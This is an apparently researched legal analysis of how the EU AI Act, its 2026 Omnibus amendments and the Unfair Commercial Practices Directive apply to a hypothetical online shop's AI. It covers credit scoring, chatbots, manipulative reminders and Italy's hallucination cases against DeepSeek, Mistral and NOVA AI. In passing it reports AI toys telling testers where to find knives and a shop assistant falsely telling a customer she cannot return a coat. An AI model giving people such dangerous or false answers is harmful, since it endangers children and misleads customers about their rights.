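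### What the recitals and the codes of conduct do in law

A recital explains why lawmakers adopted a law and what they meant by it, but it creates no duties. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the articles. In later cases, such as *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot justify interpreting the articles in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Courts use recitals when an article's wording allows more than one reading.

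So no authority can fine the shop for ignoring Recital 27, but a court could use it to interpret Article 13. Suppose the software company argues that its score is "sufficiently transparent" under that article because the shop receives a two-page manual. The judge could turn to Recital 27, where transparency includes traceability, explainability and informing deployers of a system's limits, and decide that a manual with none of this is not enough. Before the Act, the judge could have consulted the Guidelines only as an expert text, but now the legislature itself refers to them.

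Article 95, in the binding part of the Act, requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage and help companies and their associations to draw up voluntary codes of conduct. These codes can extend the requirements for high-risk systems to other systems, or cover subjects such as environmental impact, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. The listed subjects also include the elements of the "Union ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI", a phrase that makes the Guidelines sound more official than they were.

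Article 95 only requires public authorities to encourage codes of conduct, and companies may ignore them. Under Recital 165, providers of systems that are not high-risk should adapt the requirements to the lower risk. For example, an association of online retailers could agree that its members will test their AI assistants' answers about returns every month and publish the error rate. Such a measurable promise would fit Article 95, under which codes should have clear objectives and indicators of success, both of which ALTAI lacked.

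The AI Act provides no penalty for a member that breaks that promise, but consumer law might, because a shop that advertises its commitment to a code and then breaks it may be misleading its customers. Shops that never sign a code don't run this risk, so the codes will probably attract the shops whose customers least need them to sign.

### How the articles become checks

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, following Annex VI. The software company would check its quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and verify that it designed and monitors the score as the documents describe. It would then sign an EU declaration of conformity, put a CE mark on the system, as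 manufacturers do on toys, and register the system in an EU database.

Independent testing bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, can have a role in assessing biometric systems and products that already need outside checks under other laws. The final Act kept internal control for credit scoring, although Mökander and colleagues had asked for stronger safeguards.

This is still self-assessment, but unlike with ALTAI, the provider can't skip the question on bias. It must also keep the documents for ten years and show them to an authority on request. If it doesn't do this work, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms. But an authority will usually look only after something has gone wrong or somebody has complained, and most refused customers don't know enough to complain.

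Article 27 requires some deployers, such as a shop that uses credit scoring, to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the Expert Group had only recommended. The shop must describe who might be harmed, how staff oversee the system and how people can complain, and must notify the authority of the results. The AI Office is to provide a questionnaire for this, including an automated tool. The questionnaire will resemble ALTAI, except that the shop will have to submit its answers.

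The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that this rule depends on a judgment about whether an updated system is still the same system. His example is hospital software that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a month of overnight retraining, its accuracy is stable and the provider insists that nothing important has changed, but many doctors disagree. Ferrario recommends more precise and testable descriptions of what a system is for, and reports on its trustworthiness that auditors can compare over time. Without these, a credit-scoring company could call almost any update minor.

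Terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" need more detail before an engineer can test them. That detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Following them is voluntary, but if a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU's Official Journal has published, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. A standard on bias might describe how to compare refusal rates between groups and how many applicants to include. A provider that does not use a standard has to persuade the authority that its own method is good enough.

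The standards are well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. They published the first, on quality management for providers of AI systems, in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, so providers still have no harmonised standard for testing a credit score for bias or deciding how accurate it should be. The EU gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

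Writing the standards also involves value judgments. A committee of technical experts may now have to decide how large a gap between districts is unfair, or leave the decision to each company. ANEC represents consumers in this work, but companies have more money and staff to send to the meetings.

### Trustworthy or merely acceptable

The EU promises trustworthy AI in both the Guidelines and the Act. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU has come to equate trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They consider this a simplistic idea of trust and accuse the EU of overselling what its law can achieve. Drawing on earlier research on trust in public-sector AI, they warn that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves.

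The wording of the Act supports the first part of the charge. In the European Commission's text, Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges, and in practice it will be the provider. Suppose the instalment score wrongly refuses 300 of every 10,000 applicants. The software company may find this acceptable because its competitors do no better. The 300 have no say, though some of them might accept the risk if they could get a quick review by a person. The review would not make the score more accurate, but it would give them a better reason to trust the shop.

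Article 9 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, before the remaining risk can be judged acceptable. A company that knew how to cut the 300 refusals to 200 could not simply call 300 acceptable. The duty to keep monitoring the system also answers part of the complaint, because the provider must keep the system compliant after the sale. Ferrario's account of trustworthiness as a set of documented commitments, which a system meets to varying degrees over time, fits this part of the Act quite well.

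This approach can also be defended on practical grounds, because an inspector can check whether a company has tested its score and recorded the results but cannot measure whether the score deserves trust. The EU regulates toys and medical devices in a similar way, and parents benefit without needing a theory of trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's strongest point is about the label. A consumer who reads that an AI system is "trustworthy" may expect honesty and concern for her interests, when the provider has only assessed certain risks.

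The AI Act's main duties are limited to high-risk systems. In defence of this limit, the European Commission maintains on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Mökander and colleagues argued that varying the duties by level of risk offsets the Act's very broad definition of AI, which would otherwise burden many harmless programs. They reported criticism both that the proposal would stifle innovation and that it left big technology companies almost untouched, but still thought it a good starting point.

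The argument works well for scarf recommendations and less well for small losses that affect many people. Suppose 400 customers a month get a wrong answer about returns, and a quarter of them each give up a €60 refund. Together they lose €6,000 a month, about as much as the Commission expected the provider of a high-risk system to spend on compliance in total. A supporter of the Act can reply that the Act need not deal with this, because misleading customers about their rights is unlawful whether a person or a chatbot does it.

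## Which consumer uses of AI the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act sorts AI systems mostly by what they are for. It bans a few practices, attaches its main duties to high-risk systems, and requires companies to disclose chatbots and some AI-generated content. It has almost no rules for anything else. The online shop's software does several jobs, which fall into more than one class.

| What the shop's software does | Class under the AI Act | Reason |
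|---|---|---|
| Scores customers who want to pay by instalments | High-risk | Credit scoring is on the Act's list |
| Chats with customers under a human name | Disclosure | Customers could take it for a person |
| Generates photographs of models wearing the coats | Probably disclosure | Customers could take them for real photographs |
| Sends stock reminders at eleven at night | Usually no specific duties | The ban on manipulation requires significant harm |
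| Guesses that a customer is pregnant | Depends on its use | High-risk if the guess feeds into the instalment score |
| Recommends goods or sets personal prices | No specific duties | Neither use is on the list |
| Answers questions about returns | Disclosure, but no duty to be accurate | Accuracy rules cover only high-risk systems |

### What the Act bans

The European Commission counts nine banned practices, and manipulation is the most relevant to shopping. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text of Article 5, which bans manipulation only if all of these conditions are met:

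- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

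Suppose the late-night reminder persuades a customer to buy a €40 jumper he didn't want. The software sent it at that hour because he resists least then, which may well be manipulative. But he can lose €40 at most, and he can return the jumper, so the harm is not significant and the ban does not apply. The ban could apply if such reminders led a customer with a shopping addiction to run up €8,000 of debt over a year.

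The shop might also argue that nobody planned the technique, because the software worked out from sales data when each customer tends to buy. Article 5 weakens this defence because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the aim. But the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative, and a court would have to decide whether software built to maximise sales qualifies.

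Another rule in Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company can break this rule without using any hidden or deceptive technique. If the shop picked out customers who were behind with their rent and offered them instalments every evening, it might break the rule even if every offer was honest, though again only if significant harm was likely. A habit of shopping late at night is not a vulnerability of this kind. The Guidelines had no such threshold of harm and called on companies not to manipulate people unjustifiably.

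Article 5 also bans social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban applies when an AI system rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is unrelated to the original context or out of proportion to what they did. Refusing credit because of missed payments is neither unrelated nor disproportionate, but refusing it because a customer was rude to the shop's chatbot could be both.

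Of the red lines Metzinger and Bergmann listed, social scoring came closest to being banned outright. The ban on live facial recognition in public places covers only law enforcement, so a shop whose cameras recognise returning customers would instead face the high-risk rules, if data protection law allowed the cameras at all. The Act deals with AI that poses as a human through disclosure rules.

The Digital Omnibus on AI added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks them by selling a system made for that purpose, or one that predictably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

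This affects clothes shops that offer a virtual fitting room, where customers upload a photograph to see themselves in a swimsuit. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempt try-on applications that do not expose intimate parts. But if a user could type a request that made the tool remove the clothes altogether, the provider would need safeguards that reliably prevent this. The Act's duties do not extend to a person who makes such an image for purely personal purposes, so the victim would have to rely on criminal law and national rights to one's own image.

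### Credit and insurance

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk because of their purpose. Its consumer finance entries cover systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes fraud detection, so the high-risk rules do not protect a customer when software blocks an order because it flags the card as possibly stolen, even if the flag is wrong.

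The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these classes by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. Under the draft, human involvement does not take a listed use out of the high-risk class, so the shop could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve every refusal.

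Tools are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only checks whether an application form is complete might qualify. But the exemption never applies to tools that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, as the instalment score does.

Other parts of the assistant can also become high-risk, because the draft guidelines treat components that together influence a decision about a person as one system. This includes AI agents that pass work to each other. If software guesses that a customer is pregnant and the guess feeds into her instalment score, that software is part of the high-risk system. Scarf recommendations stay outside it as long as they really are separate. A shop that wants less paperwork has a good reason to keep browsing data out of its credit decisions, which also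 protects its customers' privacy.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects some people to argue that the draft is too broad because it includes general consumer lending. Paying for a €60 coat over three months is a small matter compared with a mortgage, but the provider does most of the compliance work once for the whole system, however small each purchase is.

The insurance entry is narrow and excludes car and home insurance. An AI system that doubles someone's premium for either is not high-risk, although many people need a car to get to work.

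### Toys and other products

AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product requires an outside assessment before sale. These laws include those on toys, medical devices and protective equipment, according to the online guide *High Risk AI Systems*.

This does not make every talking teddy bear high-risk. Under the amended Act, AI that serves only for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A toy maker might say its bear's chatbot only entertains children. Parents could answer that some toys PIRG tested told testers where to find knives, which is surely dangerous for a three-year-old. Even if the bear is high-risk, the recitals allow its maker to rely on harmonised standards instead of an assessment by an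 outside body, where toy law offers that choice.

The shop's connected heater would probably not be high-risk. If its cut-off is an ordinary thermostat, the cut-off is not an AI system. If the cut-off does use AI, it performs a safety function, but the heater would be high-risk only if one of the listed laws also required an outside assessment of it. Since July 2026, an assessment that concerns only radio interference, as can happen with connected devices, no longer counts.

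The Omnibus also removed machinery, such as robotic lawnmowers, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Chatbots and generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with AI. They must be told no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person (European Commission, *Article 50*). This is stricter than the Guidelines' passage on covert AI, which would have let a company wait until a customer asked.

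The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission explains in its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, that companies should interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. The shop's assistant, with its human name and staff photograph, would clearly need a notice. An automatic email confirming an order would not, because the duty covers only genuine two-way exchanges.

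The provider, in this example the software company, has the duty to inform customers. But a business that has an AI system developed and runs it under its own name is also a provider. If the shop had commissioned the assistant instead of buying a finished product, the shop would be responsible for the notice.

Article 50 also requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Customers will not normally see these marks. Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must label them visibly. A deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic.

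The Commission interprets "existing" to include people and things that could plausibly exist. The shop's AI-generated images of a model in a coat could therefore be deepfakes if customers take them for real photographs, and a label would warn them that the real coat may hang differently. The shop can publish AI-written product descriptions without a label, because the rule on text only covers publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. Such matters include consumer safety, so the shop would have to label a recall notice written by AI, unless a competent person reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility.

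Companies must also tell people when they use an emotion recognition system, which is a high-risk use as well. The Act limits this term to systems that use biometric data, such as someone's voice. The shop would have to tell callers if its telephone assistant used a system that detected anger in their voices, but this rule would not cover a chatbot that detected anger in typed messages.

### What the Act leaves alone

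The Act sets no specific duties for most shopping software, including product recommendations, personalised prices and the reminders, unless they fall under one of its bans. BEUC warned in 2022 that the Commission's proposal fell substantially short of what consumers needed.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing uses. Car insurance might qualify, since one of the areas is access to essential private services. Personalised prices for scarves probably would not. The Commission reviews the list every year and published a report on it in June 2026, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026) on the Portuguese government's digital portal.

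But a practice that the AI Act does not cover may still be illegal. Under Article 2(9), the Act does not affect other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety. The customer who wrongly believed she had to keep her coat must rely on consumer law instead.

### Complaints, explanations and collective actions

The law firm Steptoe explains that under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. The complainant need not be a victim, so a consumer organisation or a journalist could also complain. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to settle a customer's own dispute with the company.

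The Commission's AI Office will handle some complaints. It supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to act, the AI Office has four months to announce whether it will. The shop's assistant runs on another company's model, so the national authority would still supervise it.

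Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

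The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people an explanation of automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect. The article is most useful when an employee makes the final decision based on the system's score. In 2019, BEUC wanted the law to cover such cases.

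BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for guidelines that link the explanation to the right to complain. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short time if they refuse to explain. This seems sensible, because a customer who does not know that a shop used a scoring system is unlikely to request an explanation. BEUC also wants the explanation to help customers detect failures such as biased data or poor human oversight, but a shop that bought its system may not know about these failures itself.

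Organisations approved by a member state can also sue on behalf of a group of consumers under the EU's directive on representative actions, either to stop an illegal practice or to obtain remedies such as compensation. The directive has covered the AI Act since 27 July 2026, a change BEUC had campaigned for. For example, an organisation could ask a court to stop the shop from manipulating customers with shopping addictions, few of whom would sue on their own. Compensation is harder to obtain because the AI Act gives victims no right to damages, so they must base their claim on another law.

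### Fines

According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of the disclosure rules and most high-risk duties, it is €15 million or 3 per cent. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for illegal manipulation and €60 million for an undisclosed chatbot. For a shop with a turnover of €20 million, the limits would be €1.4 million and €600,000.

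The Omnibus extended the lower limits on fines to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for banned practices. The fines go to public budgets, so a customer who has lost money gets nothing from them.

### When the rules apply

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including manipulation and social scoring |
| 27 July 2026 | Collective actions under the AI Act |
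| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; complaints; the right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys |

It is unclear when consumers can start using the AI Act's right to an explanation. Sozialministerium (2025), the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which contains it. But the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. If the shop refuses a customer credit in January 2027, it could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that it owes her no explanation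 under the AI Act. She could reply that credit scoring is already in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right. Both arguments are reasonable, and she would do better to rely on data protection law in the meantime.

### Why the dates moved

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Parliament and the Council pointed to delays in the standards, in other guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies. They feared that providers would face much higher costs if they had to comply before these were in place.

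The Commission had proposed dates that depended on when the standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the standards may not be ready in time.

The Official Journal records the Parliament's vote on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, but European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

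ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, describes who supported and opposed the changes. Arba Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament, argued that they would cut bureaucracy and help start-ups. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Large technology companies also lobbied for simpler rules and more time. But some civil society organisations saw the Omnibus as a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights.

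The delay could affect many people. Suppose the online shop wrongly refuses 300 of the 10,000 instalment applications it receives each month. If the high-risk rules would have cut this to 200, the 16-month delay means 1,600 more wrongful refusals at this shop alone. This estimate assumes the rules would have worked in August 2026. But without a standard for testing bias, each software company would have had to invent its own test, and some countries would have had no authority to check it.

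Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction to the consumer groups. She argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has only given itself more time. She is largely right about credit scoring, since the duties that will apply in December 2027 are much the same as before. Her criticism is less true of other changes, such as the new bans and the narrower definition of a safety component.

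The delay also has a lasting effect. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its provider and the businesses that use it need not comply until its design changes significantly. Each month of delay lets more systems qualify for this exemption and gives software companies a reason to launch before the deadline. If the online shop's scoring system goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, a customer refused credit in 2030 may still have no right to an explanation under the AI Act.

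## Deception and manipulation: EU law on unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general ban on misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair conduct by traders (businesses that deal with consumers). It contains no rules written for AI, but it covers whatever a trader does before, during and after a sale. It therefore applies to the online shop's answers about returns and its late-night reminders, which the AI Act barely regulates. National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, with a few exceptions such as financial services.

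### The test

A consumer authority or court can work through the directive in three steps.

1. It checks the blacklist in Annex I. The practices on it are unfair in all circumstances, and nobody has to prove that they influenced anyone. One example is falsely stating that an offer will end very soon in order to rush a customer.
2. If the practice is not on the blacklist, the authority checks whether it is misleading or aggressive.
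3. If it is neither, the general clause remains. Under this clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and also distorts, or is likely to distort, consumers' economic behaviour to a material degree.

A practice is misleading if it gives false information about subjects such as the price, the product or the consumer's rights, or if it deceives people about them even though every statement is correct. Leaving out important information can also be misleading. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer.

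In all these cases except the blacklist, the practice must be likely to lead consumers to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Transactional decisions include buying, paying for, keeping or getting rid of a product, and choosing to do nothing.

The authority normally considers how the practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could foresee this, the authority considers the effect on the average member of that group instead.

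### A false answer about returns

The shop's assistant told a customer that she could not return a coat because she had bought it in a sale. This is false information about a consumer's rights, and it is likely to make an average customer keep something she would otherwise have returned. Keeping a product is a transactional decision, so the answer is misleading even though it is not on the blacklist.

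In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice held that one mistake affecting one customer can be a misleading practice. A Hungarian cable company had given a single customer the wrong date for the end of a period he had paid for, which left him with a small extra bill. The Court held that it made no difference that the company had not meant to mislead him or that he could have found the right date himself. It therefore rejected arguments similar to those the shop might make, namely that this was one mistake by a computer program, that nobody intended it, and that the returns page had the correct rule.

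The shop also cannot defend itself by proving that it chose its supplier carefully, because the Court decided in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader was professionally diligent.

A notice next to the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes would help the shop's case somewhat, since the authority looks at the whole presentation. It would still be a weak defence, because a customer who asks the shop's own assistant a simple question about her rights can reasonably expect a correct answer.

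Since May 2022 the directive has also required member states to give victims of unfair practices remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. The customer can therefore base a claim on it, which she cannot do with the AI Act. She probably won't bring a claim over one coat, and the authority may never hear of the answer unless she notices that it was false.

### The Guidelines as a standard of care

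The late-night reminder is a harder case. Stock really is running low, so the reminder is neither on the blacklist nor obviously misleading. It might be undue influence, but one message that a customer can ignore is not much pressure. An authority would probably have to use the general clause, and the Guidelines could matter there.

The directive defines professional diligence as the special skill and care reasonably expected of a trader, in line with honest market practice, good faith in the trader's field, or both. An authority could argue that the Guidelines describe this care for businesses that use AI, because they warn companies against manipulating people, their assessment list has a question on that risk, and members from industry signed the text.

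A judge could reasonably treat the Guidelines as one piece of evidence among several about whether a shop met the directive's standards of honest market practice and good faith. The Guidelines are voluntary, and there is little evidence that many retailers follow them, so the shop could fairly argue that they do not describe market practice. But the directive refers to honest practice, not merely common practice, and good faith does not depend on what competitors do. The Guidelines would carry more weight if the shop had worked through their assessment list, noted that its reminders exploited customers' habits, and sent them anyway.

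The authority would still have to prove that the reminder distorts customers' behaviour. Suppose the shop has run a trial in which 4 per cent of customers bought after a reminder at midday and 7 per cent after one at their weakest hour. The three extra purchases per 100 customers would be good evidence that timing affects buying, though the shop could still dispute that it impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision. The shop also holds the trial results, so the authority would have to know to request them.

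### When a trader advertises that it follows the Guidelines

The Guidelines can also gain legal force through the trader's own advertising. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the directive, a trader misleads consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if all of these conditions are met:

- The trader has undertaken to be bound by the code and indicates this in its dealings with consumers.
- The commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified".
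- The breach is likely to lead the average consumer to a different transactional decision.

The Guidelines may not be a code of conduct in this sense. The directive defines a code as rules for traders who undertake to be bound by them, and companies cannot sign up to the Guidelines. The December 2018 draft promised a way to endorse them formally, but the final text does not include one. A judge might accept a public statement such as "our AI complies with the EU's Ethics Guidelines" as an undertaking. If not, the authority could use the ordinary rule on misleading statements, which covers false claims about the extent of a trader's commitments.

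Most of the seven requirements would have trouble with the condition that a commitment be firm and verifiable.

| Requirement | Commitments that could pass | Commitments that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Staff can overrule the system | Respect for the customer's autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | A fallback plan exists | Accuracy, because the Guidelines set no figure |
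| Privacy and data governance | Rules on which staff may see data | Good data quality |
| Transparency | The system does not pose as a human | A "suitable" explanation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Blind customers can use the service | Removing bias "where possible" |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | All |
| Accountability | Customers have a way to seek redress | "Adequate" redress |

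Even the commitments that could pass are worded as things companies "should" do, so a shop could argue that they are only aspirational. That argument may fail if the shop has advertised that "we comply with the Guidelines", which is a firm promise, unlike "the Guidelines inspire our work".

Suppose the shop advertises that it complies with the Guidelines but gives its AI assistant a human name and a staff photograph. A customer buys an expensive washing machine because he thinks an experienced employee recommended it. The shop has broken a firm, verifiable commitment, and the breach probably affected his purchase. But he hardly needs the Guidelines, because presenting the assistant as a person is itself misleading and the AI Act has required disclosure since August 2026. The Guidelines add more where no other law clearly applies, for example if the shop falsely promises that staff can overrule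 any refusal to let a customer pay in instalments.

An awkward side effect of the rule is that a cautious lawyer will advise a shop to declare its belief in trustworthy AI, which carries almost no legal risk, rather than promise anything customers could check.

Claims on the blacklist need no such analysis. A trader may not falsely claim that it has signed a code or that a public body has approved its product. A badge reading "EU-approved trustworthy AI" on the shop's assistant would break the law even if the assistant never made a mistake.

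### Italy's cases against chatbot companies

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law and has used the rules on unfair commercial practices against several AI companies. The first was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot, like others, sometimes hallucinates, giving false answers that sound convincing. The authority opened the investigation in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026).

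ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* explains that the only warning in DeepSeek's chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when a user wrote in Italian and got an answer in Italian. The antitrust authority considered this too vague and too hard to find. It suspected that DeepSeek was leaving out information that users needed, which can be an unfair commercial practice.

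The Italian authority applied consumer law to DeepSeek's chatbot although the chatbot was free. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* reports the authority's reasoning that choosing to use a chatbot is a commercial decision even if no money changes hands. The article also mentions a dispute between the authority and Italy's communications regulator over which of them had jurisdiction. The authority's approach seems right for consumers, because someone who relies on a false answer about a medicine or a tax deadline may lose a great deal without having paid for the chatbot.

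On 16 December 2025 the authority closed the case by accepting commitments from DeepSeek, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. It then closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish company Scaleup, which runs the chatbot service NOVA AI. The notice opening the Scaleup case also concerned the kind of product the company was offering, as BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* points out.

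Reuters reported on 30 April 2026 that DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI had agreed to put permanent disclaimers in their chatbots and to inform users better on their websites and apps. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* states that the companies must also give people the information before they buy or register. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies have 120 days to comply before they could be fined.

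| Company | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Inadequate warning about false answers | Binding commitments, including investment in fewer false answers |
| Mistral | Inadequate warning about false answers | Binding commitments |
| Scaleup (NOVA AI) | Inadequate warning; unclear information about the product | Binding commitments |

The commitments produced results within months, but they ended the cases without a fine, compensation for users, or a finding that the companies had broken the law. They also left no judgment that a court elsewhere could follow.

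A permanent warning in the user's own language is an improvement, but it does not make answers more accurate, and people soon stop noticing it. DeepSeek's promise to reduce false answers may do more for consumers, though it is harder to check. The online shop should not conclude that a disclaimer is enough, because the Italian cases concerned what companies told people about a general chatbot, while the shop's assistant made a false statement about a customer's legal rights.

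The authority does impose fines in cases of plain deception. In June 2026, it fined the retailer Deghi €2 million for a countdown timer on its website (AGCM, 2026). From January 2024 to the end of 2025, Deghi repeatedly renewed expired discounts on the same terms with a new timer. The authority called this a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. The case did not involve AI, but the authority could have punished the online shop in much the same way if its reminders had falsely claimed that stock was low.

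### Gaps in the directive

In October 2024 the Commission published a fitness check (an evaluation of existing laws) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and two other consumer directives, covering 2017 to 2023. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission found that the three laws were still relevant and necessary, and that their reliance on broad principles had worked. But it also found gaps and legal uncertainty, partly because member states interpreted the same rules differently. The Law Society of Ireland's *ALG questions need for fresh EU digital law* (2026) adds that there were significant concerns about how well the rules could deal with AI and algorithmic decisions.

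BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a 2022 Commission study that found dark patterns on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps. This figure does not measure harm, because a site with one mildly annoying pop-up counts as much as one that hides the cancel button. Still, if nearly every popular site uses a practice that the law often prohibits, the prohibition is not working well.

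Legal scholars object more fundamentally that the average consumer was a sensible standard for a poster that everyone sees, but an AI system can show each person a different message. For example, a shop might send a man a reminder when he is tired and most likely to buy. An authority that considers the message's effect on an average consumer will find it harmless. It may recognise the manipulation if it treats the man as a group of one, but tiredness is not among the directive's examples of vulnerability, which are infirmity, age and credulity.

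Supporters of the concept of digital vulnerability respond that almost anyone can be vulnerable online. The trader designs the website, collects the data and tests which version sells most, while the customer sees only the version meant for her. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, calls for the law to acknowledge this structural asymmetry and to blacklist unacceptable designs. This approach focuses on the trader's methods rather than the customer's weaknesses, which are harder for an authority to examine.

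If everybody is vulnerable, an authority can no longer use the word to give extra protection to a child or a person with dementia. Traders would also find it hard to know which forms of persuasion remained legal. Blacklists avoid both problems for the practices they list, but companies can invent new practices.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

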